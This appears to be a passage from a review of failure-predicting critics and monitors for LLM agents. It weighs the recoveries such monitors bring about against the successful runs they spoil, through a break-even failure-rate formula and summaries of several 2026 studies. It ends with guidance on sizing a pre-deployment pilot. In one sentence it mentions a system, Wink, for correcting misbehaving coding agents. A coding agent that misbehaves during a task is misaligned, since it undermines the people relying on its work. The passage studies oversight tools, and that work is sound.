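A pilot on household tasks gave $p = 0.89$, $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The critic spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but there were so few of them that it still came out ahead:

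$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$$

That is a gain of about 4.5 points. If the agent had failed only 40% of the time, the same rates would have produced a loss of about 29 points. The break-even failure rate is 82%.

### Checking the pilot against the full results

In the full household runs, the effect was in the same direction as the pilot's rates predict, but smaller. Qwen failed 94% of those tasks without the critic, so the predicted gain is about 8 points, but the best of four variants gained 2.8. If the disruption rate was the same as in the pilot, the recovery rate was about 6%, half the pilot's. For GLM, which failed 85% of the time, the predicted gain is 2 points and the best variant gained 1.

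Even the 2.8-point gain is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.014, but the gain is the largest of four results, and the correction for multiple comparisons that the paper describes would raise the p-value to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

The paper also reports 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, and 66 and 31 for Qwen, pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA. These counts imply that both agents should have gained, but neither did on either benchmark in the main results. Another table presents the same recovery rates as rates per intervention, not per task, which may explain the mismatch. Either way, the pooled rates are unsuitable for the break-even formula.

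### What better detection could add

The recovery and disruption rates each depend on both the critic's accuracy and the agent's response. A run is recovered only if the critic flags it as failing and the intervention then saves it, and disrupted only if the critic flags one that would have succeeded and the intervention causes it to fail. Better detection reduces disruption by preventing false alarms, but it can't save a run when the agent doesn't know what to do differently.

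The critic was also much less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. Of the 100 runs above, 78 had three or more interventions, but only 42 would have failed without the critic. At least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded must therefore have set off an alarm. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), a review of 348 studies, points out that the AUROC came from classifier examples and the success rates from executed tasks, so the two describe different samples.

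On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded in 57% of runs without interventions, 51% with interventions triggered by the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. Raising the alarm threshold helped a little, but the best of six settings reached only 54%.

All the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues found began in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly right away. They therefore recommend against intervening that early. This probably helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because waiting until after the fifth step still left Qwen 4 points below its score without a critic.

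A larger critic was no better at prediction. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model in four ways, and the best version had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.936 for the small critic. They used only the small critic in the intervention experiments, so they didn't test whether the larger critic would have disrupted fewer runs.

To estimate the most that perfect detection could achieve, they counted the effect of undoing only in runs that failed without the critic. This removes all disruption and leaves a gain of $p\,r$. On HotPotQA the gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Dividing by each agent's failure rate shows that the agents recovered only 11 to 18% of their failures even when every alarm was correct. (Choosing the better of two finished runs, with perfect judgement, would have gained 7 to 11 points.)

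This ceiling of 4 to 8 points applies to undoing an action on one benchmark. An intervention that gives the agent useful information could have a higher ceiling.

### Whether a failing run can be saved

Two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ in whether help would prevent the failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs of household tasks to a chosen point and tried several actions from there. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, the best action was handing the task to an expert 46% of the time and giving up 48% of the time. Calibrating the risk score couldn't separate these cases, because calibration doesn't change how the runs rank by risk.

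They then trained a controller on the results of the different actions instead of on failure alone. On 300 new tasks, this controller handed over 35% of runs to the expert, GPT-5.4, and the agent succeeded in 45%. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48%, and the agent succeeded in 37%. But handing over to a stronger model is a much more powerful intervention than a warning. In a small test, prompts that asked the agent's own model to repair its work did better than continuing in at most one of eight cases.

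A correct alarm can be unnecessary too, because agents sometimes recover from an error without help, as *When to Intervene?* (2026) points out.

Starting both versions of a run from the same state also gives cleaner estimates of recovery and disruption, because some outcomes can differ by chance between separate runs. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split runs of household tasks at the moment of intervention, using a Qwen3-14B agent that always chose its most likely output. A prompt to replan when nothing was wrong lowered success by 14.9 percentage points, a net loss of ten tasks out of 67. When the agent had received an out-of-date observation, a prompt to replan, given four actions later, raised success by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

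Looking at the surroundings again worked better in the second case, with a gain of 13.4 points. Xiao and colleagues trained a controller to choose when to do this. Over 300 runs, it turned eleven failures into successes but caused two new failures, a net gain of 3 points. It never interrupted a run whose observations were correct. A simpler controller that responded to suspicious observations, and intervened about as often, gained 2 points. The difference between the two controllers could be due to chance.

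### Advice instead of a bare alarm

A prompted critic can give specific advice, as the one in Sun and colleagues' DS-MCM did. Vasudev and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the fixed warning with a message from the agent's own model. With this change, Qwen's HotPotQA score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. But the template they list for this message contains only a predicted chance of failure and an instruction to try another approach, so these results may be weak evidence of how agents respond to a real diagnosis.

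*RIPPLE* (2026) better tests how the content of advice affects recovery. It restarted a coding agent from the same point with different critiques and measured recovery over the next eight turns. Compared with no critique, a specific critique raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, a general one of the same length and style raised it by 2.2, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. The agent had been trained to write and use such critiques, so an ordinary prompted critic might help less. The result for wrong advice is also relevant to DS-MCM, since annotators rejected some of its suggestions.

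Telling an agent about alternatives may be more useful than telling it what went wrong. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used fixed rules to detect faulty tool results, such as a negative price. When a result broke a rule, the agent received a notice that named the problem and listed other tools it could use. Across four models, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

Without the notices, the agents failed 89% of these tasks, the same rate as in the household pilot. The notices rescued 62 of 285 failing runs ($r$ = 0.22) and spoiled 7 of 35 successful ones ($d$ = 0.20), and both rates were much better than in the pilot. The break-even failure rate was 48%, compared with 82% in the pilot.

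In a separate test, a notice without the list of tools did no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Moving the warnings to other steps made no detectable difference. However, the researchers had planted the faults, and alternative tools were available. An agent that has misunderstood its task may not have such an easy fix. In another environment, where agents completed 25 of 32 tasks despite the faults, the notices did not improve results.

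Sometimes the agent also needs help carrying out the advice. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026), a recovery prompt alone changed the number of completed tasks from 53 to 52 out of 134. Narrowing the list of possible actions without the prompt raised it to 58, and doing both raised it to 119.

### Prompted critics that advise during a run

SWE-PRM, a prompted critic that gives coding agents specific advice, had mixed results in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which ran each agent five times on 100 tasks. The critic uses Claude Sonnet 4 to look for known kinds of error during a run and suggest corrections.

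| Agent | Success without critic | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | +4.2 points |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | −3.2 points |

The break-even formula predicts this pattern if the recovery and disruption rates are similar for all three agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that prompts from a much stronger model help weak agents but disrupt the reasoning of strong ones. They don't report recoveries and disruptions separately for this critic, so the results fit both explanations.

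A critic can also review an action before the agent carries it out. In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a prompted reviewer checked tool calls by an agent running on GPT-4o. Average success on customer-service tasks rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from the telecoms tasks, where success rose by 23 points, while the airline and shop results fell slightly. Runs took 2.4 times as long.

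Ta and colleagues also report that, in a test of single tool calls, their best reviewer fixed 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct answers. They call the ratio of about 3 to 1 favourable, but the ratio alone doesn't show a benefit. The agent was right about 90% of the time, so these rates would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Accuracy actually rose by about one point, so the percentages must have been calculated on some other basis, which the paper doesn't make clear.

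*Wink* (2026) reports that its system for correcting misbehaving coding agents has a 91% recovery rate after a single intervention. This figure can't serve as $r$ because a model judged whether the misbehaviour had stopped within the next 15 steps, not whether the agent completed its task.

These results suggest that the formula applies to prompted critics but Vasudev and colleagues' rates do not. Good advice can raise $r$ well above what an alarm alone achieves, but it doesn't remove the risk of disruption. A prompted critic may also raise more false alarms than a trained one.

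### A 50-task pilot

Because the rates vary so much, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them before deployment. A developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic under matched conditions, then counts how many failures the critic recovers and how many successes it disrupts. They recommend deploying the critic only if the agent's failure rate is above the break-even rate by a safety margin. The estimates apply only to that agent, critic and kind of task.

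With 50 tasks, the estimates are rough. If the agent fails 89% of the time, the pilot has only five or six successes for estimating $d$. If the critic spoils three of five successes, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Running each task three times, as in the full experiments, would give 16 or 17 successes, though repeated runs of the same task add less information than new tasks.

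The net change is uncertain too. At the household pilot's rates, one run of each of the 50 tasks would produce about five recoveries and three disruptions. The estimated gain would be 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +16. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take roughly 700 tasks.

A pilot this small can still reveal a large loss. If the critic caused 15 of the 50 runs to fail and two to succeed, the estimated loss would be 26 percentage points, and even the favourable end of the interval would be a loss of about 11. Running the same tasks a second time without the critic would also show how many outcomes change by chance, which the developer could otherwise mistake for recoveries and disruptions.
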